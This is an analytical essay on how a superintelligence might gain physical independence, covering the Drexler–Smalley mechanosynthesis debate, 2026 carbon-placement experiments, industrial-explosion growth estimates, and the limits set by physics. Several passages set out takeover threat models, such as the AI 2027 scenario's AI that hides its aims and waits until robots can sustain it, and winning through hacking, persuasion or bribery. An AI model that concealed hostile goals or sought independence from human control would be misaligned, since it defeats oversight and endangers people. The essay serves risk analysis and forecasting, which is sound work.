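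### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called buckyballs. In 2001 he gave two reasons why no machine could build things atom by atom, and in 2003 he and Drexler argued about them in published letters.

Smalley called his first reason the problem of fat fingers. When an atom forms a bond, the atoms around it move too, so he thought a machine would have to control all of them at once. It would need many tiny fingers, and there isn't room for them because fingers are also made of atoms. His second reason was sticky fingers, meaning that an atom that bonds to the machine may not come off in the right place.

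Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without gripping every atom. A mechanosynthetic tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction.

Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so machines that used them couldn't make materials whose chemistry doesn't work in water. If the machines didn't use enzymes, he said, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler responded that chemists carry out many reactions without water and that his machines would work dry, using mechanical positioning instead of an enzyme's shape.

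Drexler had the better argument about whether precise molecular construction is possible, since ribosomes already do it. Smalley was right that the reactions needed to build diamond by positioning molecules existed only in theory. In the same year, researchers moved selected atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone, but did not build anything with them.

### Whether proteins already do the job best

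In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, the physicist Richard Jones argued that nature's molecular machines are soft and wet because that design suits conditions at their scale. Water molecules constantly knock everything about, liquids feel as thick as syrup, and surfaces stick together. Stiff gears would work poorly under these conditions, but proteins make use of them. Random motion brings the parts together, and sticky surfaces make them assemble without any machine to place them.

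Proteins also need less energy to assemble. Folded proteins join through weak forces, while building diamond requires breaking and making strong bonds at every step. A cell can quickly take apart a badly made protein and reuse the pieces, but a misplaced atom in diamond is hard to remove.

These are good reasons to expect the first useful nanotechnology to look like biology, but weaker reasons to think that nothing else can work, because Drexler's factories would build in a vacuum, where no water would push the parts around. The conflict between wet and dry conditions is greatest for Yudkowsky's route, which starts with proteins in water and ends with dry machines made of something like diamond. In a 2023 review of the field, titotal asked why anyone would want a wobbling biological machine to hold a tool that a computer-controlled microscope can hold much more steadily. Bone and wood show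 that proteins can help make materials other than protein, but making them doesn't require placing individual atoms.

Smaller improvements on biology might also be enough for some purposes. A redesigned microbe would not need diamond, and it could be dangerous even if it could not build chips or power stations.

### The experimental record up to 2023

titotal's review also examined how far researchers had got with Drexler's plan. The main group was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led, and whose long-term goal was a working factory that builds with diamond-like materials. According to titotal, its schedule called for programmable, parallel assembly by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030.

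Nearly all of its publications were theoretical. In one simulation, a tool carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and pulled away. The pair bonded to the surface easily but tended to come off again with the tool, because that took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. These failures were an example of Smalley's sticky-finger problem. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

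Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized Drexler's proposals, led the only experimental team. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one other group had ever imaged the atoms on the surface Moriarty's team needed, and without an image nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, where they used a microscope tip to flip atoms back and forth.

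titotal concluded that the research was "fairly dead" and guessed that at its current pace molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years, if it ever arrived. He also pointed out that tools of this kind may fuse with one another or pick up stray hydrogen, which makes it harder to run many of them side by side.

The research was more active than it appeared. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* reports that a private company, Nanofactory Corporation, was already working on molecular nanotechnology in 2008. Canadian Bank Note, which prints money and passports, bought the company in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. According to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), the company had filed patent applications instead of publishing journal papers, and the first experimental paper on its molecular tools appeared only in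 August 2025.

### What mechanosynthesis could do by 2026

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how CBN's researchers reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope. The microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a flat surface and forms an image from the electric current between them, but nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the needle are arranged. In the inverted method, a flat silicon chip moves above tall molecules that stand on another silicon surface. Each molecule acts as the needle and can also react with the chip. Chemists make these molecules, so they know the structure of each one. The researchers first used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms.

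In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported building with carbon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Their tool was a diamondoid cage topped by a germanium atom that held a pair of carbon atoms. They covered a silicon chip with hydrogen to make it unreactive, then removed two hydrogen atoms to create a place where carbon could bond. Next, they turned off the voltage and moved the chip toward the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter until the carbon bonded to it. When they moved the chip away, the link to the germanium usually broke and the carbon stayed on the chip.

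They repeated this nine times to draw an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair of atoms to one already in place, which made a chain of four. The second step matters because a machine that can only put atoms on a bare surface can't build upward.

A companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, covers bare silicon, where the same tool was much less reliable. Together, the papers report these success rates:

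| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Placing a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Placing a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Removing a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

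On bare silicon, the tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip when it was supposed to leave carbon behind. Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was therefore real but avoidable. Preparing the surface made placement reliable. To remove silicon atoms, the researchers redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing its germanium atom with carbon, and it then removed one every time.

Slashdot's *Mechanosynthesis Just Got Demonstrated. Smalley's Fat Fingers Were Wrong*, a reader's post on a technology news site, declared the debate over. The experiments do disprove the general claim that mechanical positioning can't control which bonds form. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the new tools don't work like the tweezers people once pictured, because the carbon is part of the tool until it bonds to the surface. Drexler made a similar point to Smalley in 2003. But the experiments cover a handful of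 reactions, on silicon rather than diamond, and even Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an enthusiastic account on a cryonics site, does not present them as a molecular assembler.

Error rates are still far too high to build something like Drexler's 3,500-atom gear reliably. The four consecutive carbon steps, which build a pattern of eight atoms, have about a 70 percent chance of all succeeding, found by multiplying their individual rates. At two atoms per step, the gear would take 1,750 steps. Even if each worked 97 percent of the time, the chance of a perfect gear would be less than one in 10²³. For an even chance, the tool could fail only about once in 2,500 steps, unless it could repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms, which is a first form of repair.

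Speed is a further problem. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single tool that placed two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would need about 800 million years to place them all. Making useful amounts would therefore require enormous numbers of tools working at once, which is why Drexler's plan depends on machines that build more machines. Cowie and colleagues worked in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, used up one tool molecule for every pair of atoms, and used a microscope vastly larger than anything they built with it.

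AI could help with some of this. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Placing a few carbon atoms on silicon is now existing technology (grade 1), and making larger patterns with many automated microscopes would be extended engineering (grade 2). A molecular factory that copies itself is still grade 3.

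The 2026 papers also provide some evidence on whether such work is mostly a thinking problem. Choosing the right tool molecule took thought, and changing it transformed the results. But the bond that was supposed to break and the one that was supposed to hold had calculated strengths within about one percent of each other, so the researchers had to run the experiment to find out which would usually break. A superintelligence might calculate more accurately or choose reactions with more predictable outcomes. It would probably still need tests, but nobody knows how many. The time since 2008 doesn't provide a good estimate either, because the work involved one small company and had to wait for equipment and for people to learn new techniques.

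### Whether one group would gain control

In *Total Nano Domination*, an essay from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked whether nanotechnology would spread across many countries, as computers did, or let one group get far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought no computer company could have done this, because each one buys chips and electricity from others and, even when it invents something, has to wait for its suppliers to improve. A group with mature nanotechnology could make its own solar cells and parts from atoms, which are effectively interchangeable and available everywhere. Its improvements could then build on one another without help from the rest of the economy.

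Yudkowsky cautioned that self-copying is an advanced ability that no group would have at first. It looks easy only because evolution has built it into every living cell. He thought a small early lead would probably not be enough for domination.

He was more worried about a group that used molecular computers to run simulated human researchers or a dangerous AI. In the discussion below the essay, he suggested that a cubic meter of such computers, using a megawatt of electricity, could run enough simulated researchers to outnumber a human team. The group's lead would come mainly from faster research, so the group would not have to fill the world with machines first.

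In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson says he thinks futurists are too quick to imagine inventions that make their owners self-sufficient. Modern economies are productive because people specialize and trade, so a group that cut itself off would have to be good at everything. In a chapter of *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology II*, he expects more general-purpose factories to make new designs cheaper and to move production closer to customers. That suggests many local factories with competing designs rather than one dominant factory.

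The early machines are likely to fit Hanson's view better. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that self-copying is a matter of degree, and that the first machine to copy itself would probably need carefully controlled conditions. CBN's tools need pure chemicals, a vacuum chamber and extreme cold, all of which depend on suppliers. A group would stop depending on suppliers only when its machines could also create and maintain these conditions. Yudkowsky's argument would apply if the group reached that stage well ahead of its rivals, but if getting there took years, the rivals would have time to catch up.

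### Whether the example weakens the wider argument

Some people who worry about AI wish others would stop talking about nanotechnology. *For FAI*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, complained that writers skip over the physics and that this set off its author's "crackpot alarm". titotal similarly objected to the term "diamondoid bacteria", which sounds like established science, so a reader who looks it up and finds almost nothing may conclude that the whole argument is made up.

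Readers of titotal's review disagreed about how much a flawed example should count against the wider claim. One gave the analogy of a woman who says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may still be right, but the passengers should trust her somewhat less. Another reader replied that the real claim was that a saboteur is on board, and that the boilers were only an example of what the saboteur might do.

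How much ruling out nanotechnology should lower someone's estimate of the danger depends on how likely they think a hostile superintelligence would be to win by other means. Suppose they give it a 60 percent chance of winning with nanotechnology and, independently, a 50 percent chance of winning by other means. The combined chance is 80 percent, and ruling out nanotechnology lowers it to 50. If the chance by other means were 95 percent, the total would fall only from 98 to 95. The estimate should therefore fall a good deal for people who found the danger convincing mainly because of nanotechnology, but only slightly for those who already think hacking, money and persuasion would be enough.

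Yudkowsky and Soares say their case doesn't depend on molecular nanotechnology, because they believe a superintelligence would win without it. But they also think a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful. This matters for speed, because Sable, the AI in their book, has to wait for robots, while an AI with self-copying molecular factories could stop needing people much sooner.

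## Rapid growth with robots, factories and solar power

An AI without molecular factories could still stop depending on people if it built enough robots to run its mines, power stations and chip factories. How long that takes depends on how quickly ordinary machines can make more machines.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought calls this kind of runaway growth an industrial explosion. *The Industrial Explosion* divides it into three stages. The table below lists them and adds a grade for each.

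| Stage | Estimated growth | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Tenfold output within a few years | 2 |
| Robots build robots and factories | One doubling about every year | 2 |
| Molecular machines build most things | Perhaps one doubling every few days or weeks | 3 |

When AI directs people, the workers, phones and machine tools are grade 1, but the growth is grade 2 because no manager has ever raised a whole economy's output tenfold in a few years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason may be that improving software takes new ideas, which get harder to find, while building a second, identical factory doubles output without any.

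The doubling time matters much more than the starting number of robots. Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. Starting with ten million robots would save only about three doublings.

Engineers proposed such systems long before modern AI. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, describes a 1995 design by Lackner and Wendt for a desert colony of robots called auxons, which would turn dirt, air and sunlight into solar panels and more auxons. Nobody has built such a colony. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, it would double every six months and could grow from the size of a football field to cover the continent in ten years. Ten years is too short, because twenty doublings of a football field cover an area about the size of Delaware, but covering North America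 would take only about six years more.

### An economy that makes its own workers

The most detailed estimate of robot-driven growth is in Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, but no superintelligence and no new technology. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminum. He then calculates how fast these industries as a whole could grow if robots replaced the workers and everything the industries made was reinvested.

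He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless now because nobody could staff them, but it would be worthwhile if the economy could manufacture its workers. Output would then double every 20 months even if people consumed half of it.

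The first doubling would take longer because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, from a series in which Binder sets out his calculations, models a small automated sector that receives investment from the ordinary economy. If the investment is a constant amount I per year and the automated sector can grow at a rate g, its capital after t years is

K = (I/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

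If the sector can double every year and receives equipment each year equal to 1 percent of the existing economy's capital, it takes about six years to become as large as the existing economy. With ten times the investment, it takes three. More investment brings the rapid growth forward by a few years but doesn't shorten the later doublings. In Binder's fuller model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

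An automated economy also has to make everything it uses. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), part of a NASA study, calls this the problem of closure, which covers materials, parts and methods of assembly. Binder argues that gaps need not matter at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but less well for the machines that print advanced chips, because retraining workers from other jobs can't solve a shortage of those machines.

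RAND expects far less growth. Its model suggests that adopting autonomous AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster per year. Added to ordinary growth of 2 percent, that would double the economy in about 12 years. Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, but that difference explains only part of the gap between the two estimates. The gap also shows how much depends on assuming that robots can replace workers throughout industry and that their owners will reinvest most of the output.

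### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

Energy would limit the growth of an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels. In a version of Binder's calculation with factories running at emergency capacity, the economy doubles in about seven months, but this rises to about 17 months if it runs on today's solar panels. A panel now takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as was needed to make it, a period known as its energy payback time.

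In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system that would reproduce as quickly as possible. Most of a modern panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is enough. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, would turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminum lines would carry it up to 1,000 kilometers.

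The savings come from using less material, not from better chemistry. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. For the version with batteries and 1,000-kilometer lines, the shortest possible doubling time rises as the calculation includes more of the work:

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the grid | 7 days |
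| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Time for processing and construction as well | 16 days |

Binder's four versions of the system have doubling times of nine to 23 days. Even if materials were delayed 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would be no more than about a month. At 16 days per doubling, one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could grow in about seven and a half months to 18,000 gigawatts, which is what the world now uses. Once growth stopped, robots would have to replace the whole grid every year, but that would use only about 3 percent of its energy.

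These figures are limits on how fast the power supply could grow, not forecasts for the economy. Binder assumes abundant robot labor and decades' worth of engineering advances. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the lightest workable plant for each of 36 processes. Relative to the energy passing through them, most are one to six times lighter than the nearest equivalent today, but the delivery fleet is 19 times lighter. Binder also accepts that vehicles, robots and chips could be harder to multiply than solar panels because they need longer supply chains.

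The film itself is grade 2, since perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories. An entire economy that doubled in weeks would be grade 3, because nobody knows how to make robots and chip factories that reproduce so quickly. Molecular machines might not help much with the grid. Binder points out that they would face the same limits on storing power and moving it over long distances, although a system that did everything locally might double its energy supply in days.

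### Calculating how long an invention would take

Epoch AI wants researchers to do similar calculations for other technologies. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the group objects that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular inventions are. Cotra, for example, expects molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light within a year or two of superhuman AI. Epoch AI proposes testing such claims in three steps:

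1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, including how many copies there are, how fast they work and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The AI in the second step does not have to be superintelligent. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, we would at least learn from the calculation what a superintelligence would have to do better.

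To show that early calculations can succeed, Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, 41 years before one reached space. His equation relates a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is fuel. Halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio of fueled to empty mass needed to reach the same final speed, for example from 12 to 144. He could therefore tell that liquid fuels would work and gunpowder would not. Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who worked out about 19 years early that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals almost everywhere.

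Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples and that the record might look far worse with all the failures included. The examples also support only part of the proposal. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something could work, but not how long it would take to build. The proposal's third step requires predicting a date, which Epoch AI itself says is harder than finding a plausible design.

Binder's solar grid, the only public example Epoch AI could think of, has the same gap. He calculates how fast a finished system could multiply but not how long AI would need to develop it. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and a year is 8,760 hours. An AI might predict the catalyst's lifetime from faster tests under harsher conditions. If it couldn't, it would have to test a battery for a year to learn whether it lasts that long. The planned grid could double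 more than 20 times in that year.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in 2025, describes how this growth might begin. By mid-2028, a superintelligent AI manages new industrial zones in the United States and China where governments have waived most regulations. It directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses to convert existing factories to make robots, much as car factories switched to tanks and planes in the Second World War. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones would double in about a year on their own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster.

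The one-year doubling time is based partly on the observation that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence, because a car factory doesn't make its own presses, chips or steel. Binder's tables are better evidence because they include the suppliers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts of when AI will advance more than their view of the robots. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work had moved from 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters estimate that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They also corrected their model to include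 the time needed to retrain an AI with improved software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland's median estimate is now two years, and he thinks there is roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

In *AI 2040*, a newer scenario from the same group (the AI Futures Project), the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and limit robot production. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months. The group evidently thinks rapid industrial growth doesn't require superintelligence, and Binder's calculation leads to the same conclusion.

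### What robot makers can do in 2026

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots the world produced in 2025 and how fast output was growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
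| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoid robots is unreliable because it starts from almost nothing. Most can't yet do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research and marketing.

If robots suddenly became good enough for most manual labor at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. *AI 2027* has a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, being made two years earlier, though not all of them would have to be humanoids. Denain and Rivière's estimate assumes human managers and leaves out robots that help build robots, so it is better evidence about the first few years of growth than about later growth.

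Building new factories causes much of the initial delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but comparable Western projects usually take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world production of them would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect that strong demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking.

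Dexterity is harder to judge. Binder argues that control has limited robots more than hardware has. People with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld, and human operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This is good evidence that simple hands are enough when the controller is skilled, but maintaining a chip factory is much harder than folding laundry. If robots did need humanlike hands, each might require at least three times as many reducers. There is a strong incentive to solve these problems, since Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

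### Mines, land and permits

Binder doesn't expect minerals to stop an industrial explosion. Mining is about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive ore would add little to total costs. But miners might not be able to extract the ore fast enough. His solar grid would need 1.6 million tons of iodine to supply the power the world uses today. Known reserves are about four times that, but the world produces only around 35,000 tons a year, so the grid would use more than 40 years of current production. Every mine and refinery in the supply chain would have to grow as fast as the grid, or engineers would need a design that avoids the scarce material. Binder suggests seawater as another source of iodine, at a higher cost.

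The same grid would cover at least 450,000 square kilometers, about the area of Sweden. Nobody could build that in secret, so the AI would need governments to agree or be unable to stop it. In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules during an arms race. Binder also expects competition to defeat restrictions, because a country that refused the robots would soon fall behind one that allowed them. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

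Competition would probably lead somebody to agree eventually, but not necessarily within weeks. The person who reposted the same interview (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

### Whether growth over years is still fast

An industrial explosion on Binder's schedule would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's economic test. Total production would take several years to double the first time, so it would double within a four-year period before it doubled within a single year.

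But a takeoff in AI ability could be over before the factories had doubled once. An AI might become superintelligent in three months by improving its software and then need years to build a robot workforce. In the meantime it would depend on people, who would have time to notice what it was doing. Slower factory growth would also limit how far one group could get ahead. A two-year lead would mean four times as many factories if they doubled every year, but about 17 million times as many if they doubled every month and land and materials lasted that long.

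The extra years protect people only if people use them. In *AI 2027*, the AI is already superintelligent in 2028 but waits to attack until 2030, when its robots can keep everything running. It spends those years curing diseases and making people rich, so that few people want to stop it. Lifland says the AIs in the story wait because they want to be almost certain they can survive on their own.

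## New physics and methods nobody can foresee

Robots, hacking and molecular factories are all methods that people have already thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find others that nobody has thought of, which can sound like an appeal to magic. Whether it is one depends on which of three claims a person is making:

| Claim | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI breaks known laws of physics | A machine that runs forever without fuel | 4 |
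| The AI uses laws that nobody has found | A weapon based on an undiscovered force | 4 |
| The AI uses known laws in ways nobody has thought of | An unexpected way to make a strong material cheaply | 2 or 3, depending on the method |

A new law of physics rarely overturns predictions that people have already tested. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but both give almost the same prediction for how an apple falls. An undiscovered law would also have to agree with past experiments, so any useful new effect would probably appear only under conditions that nobody has tested.

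### What the leading versions assume

No leading version of the fast takeoff argument relies on new physics. In the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend feats that are "permitted by the laws of physics". Their case for fast machine thought, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), uses 2025 hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if imitating one firing took 1,000 consecutive transistor steps, the machine would run about 10,000 times as fast as a brain. This is an estimate of what chips could do with the right program, which nobody has written yet.

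In *AGI ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky accepts that learning from data has theoretical limits but thinks they are very high.

Bostrom's routes to superintelligence also appear possible under known physics, though some would take inventions that nobody knows how to make. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists these routes as self-improving AI, computer copies of human brains, biological enhancement, and links between brains and computers.

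New physics comes up more often as an objection to AI. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, ordinary computers might never reproduce a human mind. Most researchers assume otherwise, and AI has already acquired many human abilities without such physics.

### What known limits rule out

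People often assume that a superintelligence would have almost unlimited power even if it obeyed physical law, as *The Power of Intelligence* points out. Genewein and colleagues name several limits that would apply to any AI. With rough figures added, they are:

| Limit | What it rules out | Where a takeoff on Earth would stand |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Sending a signal halfway around the world in under 67 milliseconds | It would meet this limit at once |
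| Landauer's principle | Erasing a bit at room temperature with less than about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Today's chips use a few hundred million times as much per operation, though one operation erases many bits |
| Bremermann's limit | Processing more than about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | Today's chips are more than 30 orders of magnitude below it |
| Bekenstein bound | Storing more than about 3 × 10⁴³ bits in a one-kilogram object with a radius of one meter | A two-terabyte memory card holds about 2 × 10¹³ |
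| Halting problem | A single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | An AI could still analyze many particular programs |

To a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, the 67-millisecond delay between opposite sides of the world would feel like 11 minutes. Copies that far apart would have to coordinate by something more like mail than conversation. This would be inconvenient, but human organizations managed with much slower mail for centuries.

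Some problems are provably hard. With any algorithm, the time needed to work out perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. But AlphaZero didn't need perfect play to beat Stockfish, the leading chess program of its time, losing only 24 of 1,200 games, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*. Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate answers often work well in practice.

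Other problems seem hard, but nobody has proved that they can't be solved quickly. Many scheduling puzzles, for example, have solutions that are easy to check but apparently very slow to find. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's results in 2026 candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how slow such searches must be. An AI that found much faster methods would disprove a mathematical conjecture without breaking any law of physics.

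A physical limit can also rule out one way of reaching a goal but leave others open. Suppose an AI tried to break an encrypted file by testing every possible 256-bit key, erasing just one bit per key. Even at Landauer's limit, this would take more than a trillion times the energy the sun will give off in its lifetime. But the AI could instead look for a flaw in the software or bribe somebody who has the key.

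Even a perfect learner would need experiments. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a formal version of the ideal reasoner from the falling-apple debate. No real computer can run it. AIXI is as intelligent as an agent can be by one definition, but it still has to try things to find out what kind of world it is in.

### The scientist of 1850

These limits leave a lot of room for unforeseen inventions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a scientist in 1850, who would have had great trouble guessing many inventions of the next hundred years. The scientist would not have been helpless, since Charles Babbage had already designed a programmable computer. Later inventions differ in what that scientist lacked, and the grades below are the ones they would have had in 1850:

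| Invention | What the scientist of 1850 lacked | Grade in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone (1876) | The idea of using known electrical effects to carry speech | 3 |
| Airplane (1903) | A light enough engine and a good way to steer | 3 |
| Penicillin (1928) | A fact about one kind of mold | 3 |
| Radio (1890s) | The theory of electromagnetic waves | 4 |
| Nuclear reactor (1942) | Any knowledge of atomic nuclei | 4 |

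Something graded 4 may still be possible. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry about strategies that people could not recognize in advance, asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

In 1850, physicists could not explain everyday things such as why the sun shines or what holds a molecule together. But the gaps that physicists know of today, such as the nature of dark matter, have little bearing on anything an engineer might build.

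In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives an example of how extreme conditions have to be before the known laws of physics fail. He asked on Twitter what would happen if an electron with 10⁶⁰ electronvolts of energy hit the Earth. Physicists disagreed, partly because the answer may require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has. But giving one electron that much energy would take the sun's entire output for about 13 million years, so a law that mattered only at such energies would be useless to an AI on Earth.

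*Strong uncontainability* adds that the absence of aliens is weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because such travel would make it even harder to explain why none have reached us.

An AI would also need time to find new laws of physics. Much of the evidence behind the theory of radio waves already existed in 1850, so a better thinker might have worked out the theory sooner. But physicists found atomic nuclei only through experiments that nobody had done by then.

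Many major inventions need no new laws of physics. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes jet aircraft, radar and penicillin in its list of new technologies from 1925 to 2025, and all three work by physics known before 1925. Known laws can also have consequences that nobody has worked out. Physicists know the quantum equation that governs water molecules, but Nielsen wrote that they still couldn't derive the ordinary equations for flowing water from it. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, dates from the 1970s but relies partly on mathematics that was already centuries old. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to discover many such consequences.

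Nielsen worries that some of them could be "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple ways to destroy the world. A fictional example is Kurt Vonnegut's ice-nine, a form of ice that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. Nielsen argues that such ice could be possible even though it has never formed naturally, because a designer might find a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules that chance would miss. As a partial precedent, he cites the microbes that began filling the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago and probably poisoned much of the life of the time. This is good evidence that a new chemical process can transform a planet, but the change took millions of years.

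### Why nobody can list a smarter agent's options

Yudkowsky argues that people can't list a smarter agent's options in advance. The entry *Cognitive uncontainability* on Arbital, a reference site he helped create, explains this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict its exact moves, but can still predict that it will win.

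An agent's methods are harder to predict if it also knows facts that its opponents don't. In the 11th century, a person who wanted a cooler house might have thought of running stream water through it. Even with a drawing of an air conditioner, they would not have seen why it should cool the house, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature.

How unpredictable an agent can be depends on the subject. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. *Strong uncontainability* adds that no amount of intelligence would turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Human psychology probably leaves more room for surprises because it is much less well understood. The real world also offers options outside the formal rules. *Real is rich* points out that a chess player can win by bribing the opponent or switching pieces when the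 opponent isn't looking.

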